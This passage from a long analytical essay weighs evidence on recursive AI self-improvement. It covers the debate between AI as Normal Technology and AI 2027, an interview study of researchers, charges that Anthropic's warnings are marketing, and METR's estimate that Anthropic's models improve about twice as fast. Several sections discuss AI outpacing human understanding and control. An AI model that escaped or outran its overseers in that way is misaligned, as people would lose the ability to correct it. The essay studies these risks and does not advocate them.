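The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor come closest to calling self-improvement irrelevant. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world profoundly but gradually. They argue that AI's benefits and risks come mainly from deployment, so the speed of progress in methods is "not directly relevant to the question of impacts". They say this would hold even if research could go arbitrarily fast. According to O'Reilly, they don't expect recursive self-improvement to be an exception.

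These skeptics argue that a new capability has to become a useful product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations then have to change how they work. The last stage can take decades. In his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology), Narayanan describes how factory owners gained little when they first replaced their steam engines with electric power. They took about 40 years to work out that electricity let them rearrange the whole factory around the assembly line, a change that also required new training and new labour laws.

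Safety concerns also slow adoption. Their essay mentions a sepsis prediction tool that appeared accurate in the developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Failures like that give hospitals good reason to be careful.

The AI Futures Project replies that the most aggressive users set the pace, not cautious hospitals. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which legal professionals' use of AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Narayanan and Kapoor respond in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that figures like these include very light use. In an American Medical Association survey, for example, most doctors used AI, but that majority included those who used it to transcribe notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

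Both sets of figures can be right, since people may try a tool quickly and take years to rely on it. But the argument about self-improvement doesn't depend on how quickly doctors adopt AI. The adopters that matter most in *AI 2027* are the AI companies, along with governments and the armed forces. AI companies are skilled users, face little regulation, and already use their own latest models. Anthropic says its staff copied short pieces of code from chatbots between 2023 and 2025, and by 2025–2026 had agents that could sometimes write entire files. Slow adoption elsewhere is therefore a poor reason to expect slow self-improvement, though a much better one to expect a delay between faster research and its effects on the rest of the world.

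The AI 2027 team calls recursive self-improvement "our key point of disagreement, but something of a sideshow" in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. The essay does mention it only briefly, after a passage about whether AI researchers crowd around popular ideas. Narayanan and Kapoor say they keep it brief because their main argument should hold however fast methods improve.

The AI Futures Project also overstates what Narayanan and Kapoor concede. It writes that they admit AI research is going very fast "by all metrics", but in the passage it quotes, they say only that the number of papers is growing exponentially, and then question whether more papers mean more progress. A fairer criticism is that their argument depends almost entirely on one premise, that obstacles outside the laboratory would hold back even a vastly more capable AI, and that they spend little time defending it.

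Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that they could have been much more explicit in AI as Normal Technology, but their later reply defends treating self-improvement as minor. They don't expect it to produce superintelligence, because an AI can't remove external obstacles by improving its own technical design. A new medical treatment, for example, may need thousands of patients and 10 to 15 years of clinical trials. AI 2027 predicts that superintelligent AI will help overcome such obstacles, for example by persuading officials to cut red tape. That might shorten an approval process, but a trial would still have to wait for the disease to progress.

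In a footnote to the same reply, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement is achieved. This weakens the claim of irrelevance, because an irrelevant development wouldn't make the thesis less likely. Their position is better described as a judgement that self-improvement probably won't matter, because they think external limits will probably hold.

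*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, sets out what the two teams agree on. They define strong artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and cooperate at least as well as the best people. Both teams agree that strong AGI will not be a normal technology if companies develop and deploy it within the next decade. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this will happen, because they think strong AGI can't be developed in a laboratory alone and will need slow feedback from the real world. Both teams also think that rapid progress in secret would be dangerous and that governments should watch for it.

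The disagreement is therefore about whether AI companies can reach strong AGI mainly by automating their own research. The answer depends on how much of what AI needs to learn is available inside the companies, so evidence that hospitals adopt software slowly can't settle it.

Narayanan has since become more open to self-improvement being close. In 2025, he and Kapoor thought the AI community was "nowhere close" to it. In the 2026 keynote, he calls it achievable in the laboratory. He also says that his framework applies unless a discontinuity, such as self-improvement, makes future impacts very different from past ones. But he still thinks most people overestimate its consequences. He treats recursive self-improvement, humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence as four separate achievements, none of which guarantees another.

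Part of his reasoning is that AI learns best where it can check its answers. He thinks near-term self-improvement could greatly increase speed and efficiency, which are easy to measure, but sees creativity as a much harder problem. But gains in efficiency alone could lead to further self-improvement. If the artificial researchers lacked some essential ability, that would probably limit the process later.

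AI as Normal Technology also argues that many tasks resemble long-range weather forecasting, where chaos makes precise predictions impossible, and that people with good tools are already close to the limit of what is achievable. The AI 2027 authors accept that such limits exist but see no reason to expect them near the current human level. Neither side has a general way to find the limit for a given task.

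The deployment argument is less convincing about misuse, as Kapoor and Narayanan partly recognise. In a May 2026 essay, they write that an attacker doesn't have to go through the slow process of organisational adoption to cause harm. Their case about misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society prepares. They add that testing models before release could give defenders more time. If defenders need time, the speed at which new capabilities arrive matters directly, even if ordinary businesses take decades to change.

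The same is true of dangers inside AI companies, where staff use a model before anyone outside can buy it. The 2025 essay also excludes military AI, which AI 2027 treats as central to any arms race. The claim that research speed is irrelevant is therefore strongest for jobs and economic growth, and much weaker for the risks that worry proponents most.

### If AI already helps to build AI, why expect a sudden change?

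In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also expect automation to keep increasing gradually, with no single moment at which recursive self-improvement arrives, because AI development already relies heavily on AI. Chollet similarly argues that civilisation has been improving itself for a long time.

AI research has precedents too. In the 2026 keynote, Narayanan imagines a company announcing that its AI has built its own successor. The AI may only have proposed many small changes, tested them automatically and kept the ones that worked. AutoML systems have long done this, and nobody called them superintelligent. Replacing the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people whose ideas improve AI would be a very different achievement.

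The AI 2027 authors agree that change will be continuous, and their own model contains no sudden jumps. But even if automation increases steadily, progress may not. Suppose that AI takes over another 10 percentage points of research work every year, and that it does its share instantly. By Amdahl's law, people's share then sets the pace:

| Year | Share of the work AI does | Speed compared with research without AI |
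|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2 times |
| 1 | 60% | 2.5 times |
| 2 | 70% | 3.3 times |
| 3 | 80% | 5 times |
| 4 | 90% | 10 times |
| 5 | 100% | No limit from human labour |

In this example, automation grows at a constant rate, but research speed rises by only half a step in the first year and doubles in the fourth. Real research would speed up less, because experiments take time and the last tasks may be the hardest to automate.

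The example also shows why gradual progress so far is weak evidence for either side. In the Asterisk statement, both teams expect that before strong AGI, automating one part of AI research will leave another part as the bottleneck, so progress will speed up but not dramatically. They disagree about what happens once AI can do the remaining parts too. The statement grew out of a July 2025 workshop where participants spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none.

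Yudkowsky objects to treating a familiar process as a safe one. A nuclear explosion is also a feedback loop, in which neutrons release more neutrons, and it is much faster than the growth of an investment portfolio. MIRI is right that both are loops, but the comparison doesn't show which one AI research resembles, so proponents still need evidence about how fast AI self-improvement would be.

On its own, the gradualness argument supports a low probability only for a sudden start. It comes closest to neglect when people use it to dismiss the whole subject, because the existence of a loop doesn't tell us how fast it will become. Lambert avoids this mistake by explaining why he expects friction to increase. In Interconnects, he writes that recursive self-improvement requires that models can keep producing better models, that each generation brings a larger improvement than the last, and that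 the loop continues without losing efficiency.

The last condition is too strict if it means progress can never get harder. In the simple model, the loop speeds up whenever r is above 1, even though each doubling of software efficiency takes more research effort than the one before. Friction would have to grow faster than the research workforce to make Lambert's straighter line more likely than an accelerating curve.

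## Why do researchers in AI companies and universities judge it so differently?

The arguments for and against an intelligence explosion are public, but researchers who know them well still disagree, and their views tend to match those of the people they work with. The most detailed evidence for this comes from an interview study that Severin Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger published in March 2026. Field later described the results for a wider audience in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (2026) and added his own conclusions.

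### What 25 researchers told Field

Field and his colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Nine worked at universities, seven at frontier AI companies, three elsewhere in industry and two at nonprofits. The other four had left frontier companies. The team approached leading researchers, deliberately included contrarians, and asked each participant to suggest others, so the sample was not random.

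Every interview covered the same 14 core questions, including whether the participant expected an intelligence explosion and how automated AI research compared with other AI risks. Field developed the categories for the answers as he read the transcripts. For some of them, he also used an AI model to extract the relevant quotations and give each person's position a code.

Twenty of the 25 researchers interviewed named automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Compute came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five.

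With only 25 participants, these groups must overlap by at least 11 people, who both ranked automated AI research among the worst risks and expressed doubt about explosive growth. They still did not treat self-improvement as minor, because a large but limited acceleration could cause the two problems participants most often worried about. Eighteen participants thought automated research would make other AI risks worse, and 17 feared that AI would advance faster than people could understand or control it.

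Company and university researchers disagreed most clearly about how hard the remaining problems are. Of the 21 people who gave a clear answer, 12 expected present trends to continue until AI could match the work of human researchers. Most company researchers saw a clear path to that point. Academics were more divided, and several thought major obstacles would require new ideas. One doctoral student doubted that current language models could produce a paradigm-shifting idea, partly because nobody can recognise one in advance.

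Some participants did not fit the pattern. One professor saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work, while a researcher at a frontier company expected gradual change and criticised the "all or nothing" view of self-improvement. Academics did not generally think the risk was small, either. At most five participants left it out of their top risks, so at least four of the nine academics included it.

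The study is more useful for understanding people's reasons than for estimating how common their views are. Only about one in seven of those invited took part, and people who already cared about the subject may have been more likely to accept. Participants who suggested other people to include may have chosen people who agreed with them. Field developed the categories alone, so nobody knows whether a second reader would have sorted the answers the same way. The groups are so small that replacing two or three academics could have changed the comparison. The ML Alignment & Theory Scholars Program, which trains AI safety researchers, funded the study. That doesn't make the results wrong, but skeptics could reasonably ask for a larger study from someone else.

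### What would have changed their minds?

In 22 of the interviews, participants discussed what evidence would considerably change their view. Coding ability came up most often, in eight of them. The more specific suggestions included AI that could:

- write 10,000 lines of entirely correct code, enough to rewrite most of PyTorch, a popular software library for building neural networks;
- complete tasks that take a person 40 hours;
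- train a language model with 7 billion weights almost unaided, even if it didn't succeed reliably;
- make AI researchers ten times as productive;
- propose a new approach to the later stages of training and show that it works on a model with about 30 billion weights;
- judge research ideas well in a field it hadn't trained on.

Another participant, a forecaster, said a fast takeoff would look more likely if companies kept their most advanced systems for internal use. A company researcher would take notice if people could no longer understand how a model works.

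AI has since passed some of these milestones or come close. Field mentions the "AI Scientist" from the company Sakana, which has produced peer-reviewed workshop papers, and a system by Andrej Karpathy in which an agent repeatedly changes code, trains a model and decides whether to keep the change. He also lists top results at the International Mathematical Olympiad as a milestone passed since the interviews, although one participant already cited them as evidence in 2025. The Economist's June 2026 article *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?*, carried by Hindustan Times, says Anthropic's latest systems could complete tasks that take a person more than a working day.

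Vincent Conitzer, an academic AI researcher, tried a small version of the training milestone himself. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) describes asking an AI to train the largest language model it could from scratch. The AI did so after a single prompt, and when he asked for improvements, it tried several with some success. The resulting model was poor, which didn't surprise him, since an ordinary user gets little compute. His experiment shows that AI can carry out many of the steps alone, but he doesn't think it shows that AI can invent a radically better method.

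The milestones that depend on judgement are harder to meet. Fifteen participants distinguished between carrying out research and coming up with good ideas, and many expected the second to be harder to automate. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes an experiment from the summer of 2026 that supports them. AI agents received research questions from unpublished papers submitted to a major conference, and the human researchers graded the results. The agents could build the software for an experiment, but they kept following approaches that had obviously failed.

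The productivity milestone is also some way off. Basu (2026) reports in *AI's great divergence* that in November 2026 OpenAI released its first model to reach the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI compares this to giving every researcher another highly capable engineer. That is a lot of help, but much less than a tenfold gain.

### Two kinds of workplace

Academics told Field that universities reward criticism. One professor said that if you don't criticise an idea, people assume you don't know enough about it. Another participant said that academics who talk about an intelligence explosion risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a third mentioned fear of losing funding. Conitzer traces academics' caution to the "AI winters", periods when AI researchers had a bad reputation because they had promised far too much.

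Company researchers described almost the opposite experience. Their leaders bring up self-improvement themselves and encourage staff to discuss it. The researchers also see new models before the public does. One participant said that people inside the companies remember that the objections of two and four years ago turned out to be false.

Field reports two further explanations from his interviews. People who believe in the technology are more likely to join AI companies, and the companies have a reason to exaggerate because they answer to investors.

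If company researchers are more confident because they have seen more, academics should probably give their opinion extra weight. But if people who already expect an intelligence explosion choose to work at AI companies, the agreement inside those companies is much weaker evidence than it seems, because hiring more of these people doesn't add independent reasons to expect one. The same process affects universities, since each believer who leaves for a company makes the remaining academics more skeptical on average, even if nobody changes their mind.

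The four participants who had left frontier companies might help separate these explanations, since they had seen the progress from inside but no longer worked there. Their views were mixed, and four people are too few to support a conclusion.

Working close to AI research can also mislead company staff, because they may be seeing AI at its best. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, confirms that the companies' use of AI in research is real and widespread. One company employee had used internal tools to make about a thousand training environments, far more than he could have made alone. But Toner and colleagues point out that these researchers know exactly which tasks suit their models, and that the companies adapt the models to AI research.

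More access might not produce agreement. The workshop included people from companies, universities, government and civil society, and those with strong views still tended to form two groups that talked past each other. For example, AI models at the time had trouble using a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expected slow progress could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expected fast progress could blame the software that connected the model to the computer. Toner and colleagues conclude that new data may not resolve the dispute, because each side can explain an unwelcome result as temporary.

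Only four of the 20 participants who gave Field a clear answer expected companies to publicly release models capable of AI research. If companies keep such models to themselves, academics will have to rely even more on what the companies choose to disclose.

The divide may be narrower on other questions about AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) presents a panel of experts that includes 76 computer scientists, most of them professors, and 76 people from industry. It found no systematic differences between the beliefs of computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals. The sample is larger than Field's, but the finding doesn't contradict his results, because the panel's first surveys covered general AI progress, science and adoption, and its "industry" group includes many people outside the frontier companies. Two people could agree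 on how capable AI will be in 2030 and still disagree about whether it will then improve itself at an accelerating rate.

Academic attitudes are changing too. Conitzer remembers a 2017 conference where the first thing a stranger asked him was when he thought the intelligence explosion would happen. The question took him aback, but less than a decade later he was writing a paper on the subject. He still finds academics more cautious than other AI researchers, but says it is now very hard to find a task they would confidently call out of AI's reach.

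In 2026 ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, held a workshop on recursive self-improvement. The workshop's *Accepted Papers* page lists 110 papers, but the organisers used the term broadly enough to include agents that rewrite their own prompts. The workshop is therefore evidence that academics can now work on self-improvement without embarrassment, but not that they expect an intelligence explosion.

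### Reports from China and Europe

Field's participants also described differences between countries. A professor from China said that people there don't think an intelligence explosion is possible, or think it is years away, and that Chinese AI companies mainly want to make money from useful products. Several views from Europe, particularly Germany and Britain, were similarly skeptical. These are impressions from a handful of people, and Field and his colleagues call them speculative.

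The pseudonymous author 不懂经也叔的Rust (2026) expresses a similar attitude in *泡沫将裂？* ("Is the bubble about to burst?"), a July 2026 commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu. The author argues that the most expensive part of AI is the story that persuades everyone to keep paying for it, and calls Anthropic's account of self-improvement the most polished version of that story. In its summary of the piece, Huxiu accuses Anthropic of passing off the automation of engineering as recursive self-improvement.

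If the Chinese professor is right, the desire for profit can't fully explain why American companies talk so much about self-improvement, because Chinese companies want profits too. American companies may depend more on investors who will pay for a distant prospect, or their staff may believe in self-improvement more. Naam's reference to Alibaba's strong claims suggests that some Chinese companies talk about it too.

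### Is it marketing?

Anthropic published *When AI builds itself* on 4 June 2026, a few days after filing confidentially for an initial public offering (IPO). Many critics thought the timing was suspicious. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, who wrote that the big companies were all jumping on the "hype train". In The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026), the AI critic Gary Marcus says the companies' talk of a possible slowdown "comes off to me as pre-IPO marketing".

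Others suspect a political motive. According to The Star, David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's top AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to get regulations that would shut out competitors, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun has made a similar argument. Techzine writes that such warnings impress investors and that Anthropic wants to keep it difficult for others to build frontier models.

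Axios' *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, chief executive of rival OpenAI, also accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" in April over its restricted release of the model Mythos. By June, OpenAI was itself predicting that recursive self-improvement would arrive by March 2028.

Critics repeated the criticism around Anthropic's stock market debut on 19 November. Two days earlier, Salvaggio mentioned the excitement about self-improvement alongside the $1.4 trillion valuation the company hoped for, and called the intelligence explosion one of the promises of the AI boom. In early December, Higgins dismissed fears of self-improvement as an unfounded panic, though he granted that the idea is concerning on the face of it (*Hyster-AI*, 2026).

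Some of these critics question whether the companies really want to slow down, a separate question from whether self-improvement is close. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he thinks Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to keep going at full speed. Even if Giansiracusa is right, Amodei may sincerely expect self-improvement soon. An executive who expected it might be especially eager to get there first.

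A motive to say something is a reason to give the statement less weight, but it doesn't make the statement false. Suppose you think there is a 30% chance that AI research is close to full automation. A company that benefits from saying so might say it 90% of the time if it is true and 80% if it is false. The company's statement should then raise your estimate only to about 33%. If a disinterested observer would say it 90% of the time if it is true but only 20% if it is false, the same statement from them should raise your estimate to about 66%. The company's motive makes its statement almost useless as evidence, but gives you no reason to go below 30%. Likewise, if professors would criticise the idea whether or not it was right, their criticism tells you little.

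It is also unclear how well the marketing explanation fits. Conitzer wonders whether any company would advertise its product by emphasising how much damage it could do. Perhaps one would, since calling a model dangerously powerful also advertises its power. In *RSI Is the New AGI*, Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, says that he sees some marketing in Anthropic's account but also "a lot of very sincere beliefs". Even if Anthropic means what it says, it could be wrong about how close self-improvement is.

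Evidence from people with less to gain is more useful. Field's participants spoke anonymously, months before Anthropic filed to go public, and the company researchers among them still took self-improvement seriously. A public statement from July 2026 is weaker evidence. More than 1,200 employees of frontier companies signed its warning that the companies could be close to automating AI research, but Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed it, so their staff risked little by signing. The signatories also disagreed about what should follow. Danny Sawyer of Google signed even though he thought deliberately controlling the pace might do more harm than good, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

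People who resign give up more. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic in 2026 and wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Fortune (2026) groups his resignation with those of Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February, warning that the world was in peril, and Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's risks. A wish to sell Anthropic's shares is a poor explanation for these resignations and warnings. But all three had chosen to work at AI companies, so self-selection could still have shaped their views. Only Coxon's warning was specifically about self-improvement.

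Outside evaluators provide another check. Basu reports that METR studied Anthropic from the inside and found that the company's models were improving at nearly twice their historical pace, largely because of AI. Salvaggio replies that METR has close ties to the industry, that Anthropic commissioned the report, and that the company redacted the evidence METR had found most useful. Those are good reasons to want a second assessment from someone else, but they don't show a mistake in METR's.

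Salvaggio's better objection is that the gains METR measured may not carry over to research judgement, because many of the measures came from benchmarks whose answers a computer can check. The strength of this objection does not depend on Anthropic's interest in selling shares.

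## How much is AI speeding up AI research now?

In October 2026, Anthropic's employees estimated in informal polls that the company's newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR, which had just spent eleven weeks studying AI development inside the company, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. Both figures could be right, because if AI made 55% of the research work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the research as a whole would go about twice as fast.

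### A person, a company and a loop

The polls measured uplift, the factor by which AI raises one worker's output. METR was trying to measure speedup, which is how much faster a company's models improve because of AI. The intelligence explosion depends instead on whether the loop is self-sustaining and would keep accelerating even if the company got no more staff or chips.

When AI makes some of a company's work much faster, the company's overall progress usually speeds up by less. *My picture of the present in AI*, an online essay, estimates that AI made engineering work 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Engineering is only part of researchers' work, and finding better algorithms also takes compute for experiments. Better algorithms probably account for 60–80% of AI progress, and the rest comes from larger training runs and more data.

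A company's speedup also doesn't show whether the loop sustains itself, because that depends on how much the next model adds to research. Suppose a company doubles its pace by giving every researcher an AI agent, but later agents are no more useful. It would make ten years of progress in five, but its progress would not accelerate any further.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The best public evidence on how much AI is speeding up research at a company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff interviewed about fifteen employees. METR also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal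 data on training compute, algorithmic efficiency, headcount, code and spending on AI agents. Anthropic refused a few of METR's requests. It didn't pay METR, but it gave METR free use of its models.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

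After also considering the interviews and unpublished data, most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3, and they still disagree among themselves.

The result depends partly on models that the public can't use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones, which METR knew as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them between July and October 2026. The company had reported a speedup of 1.7 when it released Haiku 5.5, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in his newsletter,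 thezvi, that the public models alone could suggest that Anthropic made one big jump with Mythos and otherwise kept its old pace, but he thinks the unreleased models rule that out.

#### Did AI cause the speedup?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is much more confident that AI accounts for most of the acceleration than it is in the exact figure, and it thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Any such estimate relies on judgement, because no one can observe the same period without AI.

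The 80% refers to the acceleration, not to all of Anthropic's progress. If a company goes from a pace of 1 to a pace of 1.9, and AI supplies 80% of the extra 0.9, its pace without that help would be about 1.18. AI would then have made progress about 1.6 times as fast. The same calculation gives these results for other speedups:

| Overall speedup | Due to AI, if its share is 80% | Due to AI, if its share is 50% |
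|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 1.9 times | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
| 3 times | 2.1 times | 1.5 times |

METR's evidence is compatible with anything from a slight speedup from AI to a doubling of speed. The middle of that range is still higher than the 1.15x to 1.2x speedup in *My picture of the present in AI*.

Anthropic's training runs were already growing before October 2025, so compute could explain the doubling only if it had started growing faster. METR saw the company's internal figures for training compute and is confident that faster growth in compute didn't cause the acceleration.

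Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities, which fits this finding. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations. Outsiders have usually overestimated that number, so they have probably underestimated how much software contributed.

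If training compute kept growing at its old rate, software progress had to speed up by more than total progress did. For example, if better algorithms used to supply 60–80% of progress and nothing else changed, algorithms would have to improve about 2.3 to 2.7 times as fast as before to double the overall pace.

Compute still matters, and Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. METR excluded faster growth in training compute as the cause, but companies also need chips to run experiments and the agents that help their researchers. An acceleration due to AI can therefore also be due to compute, if the company got the extra help by running many more agents.

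#### Did METR find a bottleneck?

METR found no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It also found no strong diminishing returns, and concluded that even faster acceleration is a significant risk.

This finding is evidence against the view of some skeptics that a shortage of chips or data was already holding the loop back. It is weaker evidence against the view that the shortage will become serious only once research labour has grown a thousandfold. METR isn't confident in the finding, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

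Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them. It can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon. According to an Associated Press report on the assessment, carried by KSL, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but thought it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

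### How far can outsiders trust the estimate?

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepts that the removals make METR's work harder to check. He argues that the details are commercially sensitive and would help other companies speed up too.

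That is a plausible reason for secrecy, but it means readers can't test the conclusion. Mowshowitz infers that the full case must be stronger than the public one. It may be, since METR saw more than it could publish. But METR also writes that much of the unpublished evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's are sure how to combine it.

METR disclosed other weaknesses in the process. One member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised a company's redactions.

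#### Did Anthropic exaggerate?

In August 2026, Anthropic described its progress more modestly in public than in private, the opposite of what you would expect if it were exaggerating to impress investors. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of a risk report the company wrote that month. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its best estimate just below 2. It thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a factor above 2 plausible.

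METR calculated from private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

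This is some evidence against the marketing explanation, but it doesn't refute it. A company may want to impress investors with a high figure, but if it has a safety threshold, it also has a reason to report a figure below that threshold. Outsiders can't tell how much either motive affected the numbers.

#### Is the index measuring the right thing?

The index favours tasks whose answers a computer can easily check. These are also the easiest tasks for companies to train their models on, so the scores may rise faster than the models' usefulness. The benchmarks are becoming less informative because the best models score close to the maximum.

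Anthropic's Model 2 illustrates the opposite problem. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, it scores only 1.5 points higher than Mythos 5 on the index, or about a month of progress. But on Anthropic's test of how well a model can substitute for its researchers, Model 2 scored well above Mythos Preview's 54.8%. Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic left some general skills out of Model 2 because it intended the model only for internal use. If so, the index could miss the kind of improvement that matters most for recursive self-improvement.

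METR also mentions evidence that growth in the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects. The focus on checkable tasks is therefore a reason to widen the uncertainty around the estimate, not only to lower it.

#### Twice as fast as what?

A speedup is a ratio, so it can be high because recent progress was fast or because earlier progress was slow. METR warns that Anthropic's growth rate from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low. If the company's normal rate were 20% higher than that, the speedup would fall from 1.9 to about 1.6.

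When METR included models from all developers, it got only 1.4. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores understated how good its models were, which would make its recent growth look too fast. The other is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Only the first explanation is a reason to lower the estimate for Anthropic.

METR also tried other reasonable ways of analysing the data and got results between 1.1 and 2.9. A result of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. The interviews and unpublished data make such a low figure look unlikely, but the public evidence alone can't rule it out.

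### Do people know how much AI helps them?

METR has good reason not to rely on the 12-fold estimate from Anthropic's staff. In its 2025 experiment, experienced programmers were slower with AI but thought they had been faster. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in large software projects, on which they had worked for five years on average. For each task, the researchers randomly chose whether the developer could use AI. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the summary of the study, by Joel Becker and colleagues.

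The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a saving of 39%, and machine learning experts had predicted 38%.

The trial tested tools from early 2025, mostly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so it is no longer evidence that AI slows programmers down. In an update from February 2026, METR reported results for newer tools:

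| Group | Change in time per task | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Developers in the early 2025 study | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Some of the same developers, later study | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Newly recruited developers, later study | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so these results alone don't establish a benefit. METR still thinks that AI from late 2025 probably sped up these developers, and that the true gain could be much larger than the table suggests. The people who benefit most from AI have the strongest reason to avoid an experiment in which they may have to work without it, and they may also withhold the tasks where it helps most. This problem gets worse as AI becomes more useful.

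#### Surveys and polls

Surveys avoid that problem, but they rely on people's own estimates, which proved unreliable in METR's 2025 trial. In a survey METR published in May 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but producing work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. Someone who can write a report in a third of the time may write more reports, but the extra ones are probably less important. Looking back, respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, around the time METR's trial found that it slowed developers down.

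Anthropic's informal polls are weaker evidence than this survey. Staff answered them on Slack with little effort, and their latest estimate was double their estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR calls the answers very weak evidence about the company's speed. In May, its review of Anthropic's February risk report had already criticised a staff survey for its sample size, wording and broad answer categories. People also find it hard to estimate how long a task would have taken without AI, especially one they would otherwise never have attempted.

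#### Eight times as much code

Code output is easier for a company to measure than research progress. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In a July METR note, Kwa (2026) argues that this implies coding agents alone give each researcher a more than twofold uplift.

To estimate how much extra code increases research output, suppose that output depends on both code and other work, and that multiplying the code by 8 multiplies output by 8^a, where a is the importance of code, from 0 to 1. Output then rises 1.5-fold if a is one fifth, doubles if a is one third, and rises 2.8-fold if a is one half.

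Kwa assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025. If agents write three lines where a person would have written one, the true gain is much smaller. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion. Even if he is right, his figure is for an individual's uplift, so the company's speedup would probably be lower.

A better test would compare the same AI researchers working with and without AI. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR considers such an experiment hard to organise but extremely informative. An AI company would have to take AI tools away from some of its highest-paid staff for long enough to see a difference in their research.

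### How much research can AI do alone?

The evidence on AI working alone is more mixed. Models have improved quickly on tests with a clear goal. In its essay on AI building itself, Anthropic cites CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024. Fifteen months later, they were close to the maximum score.

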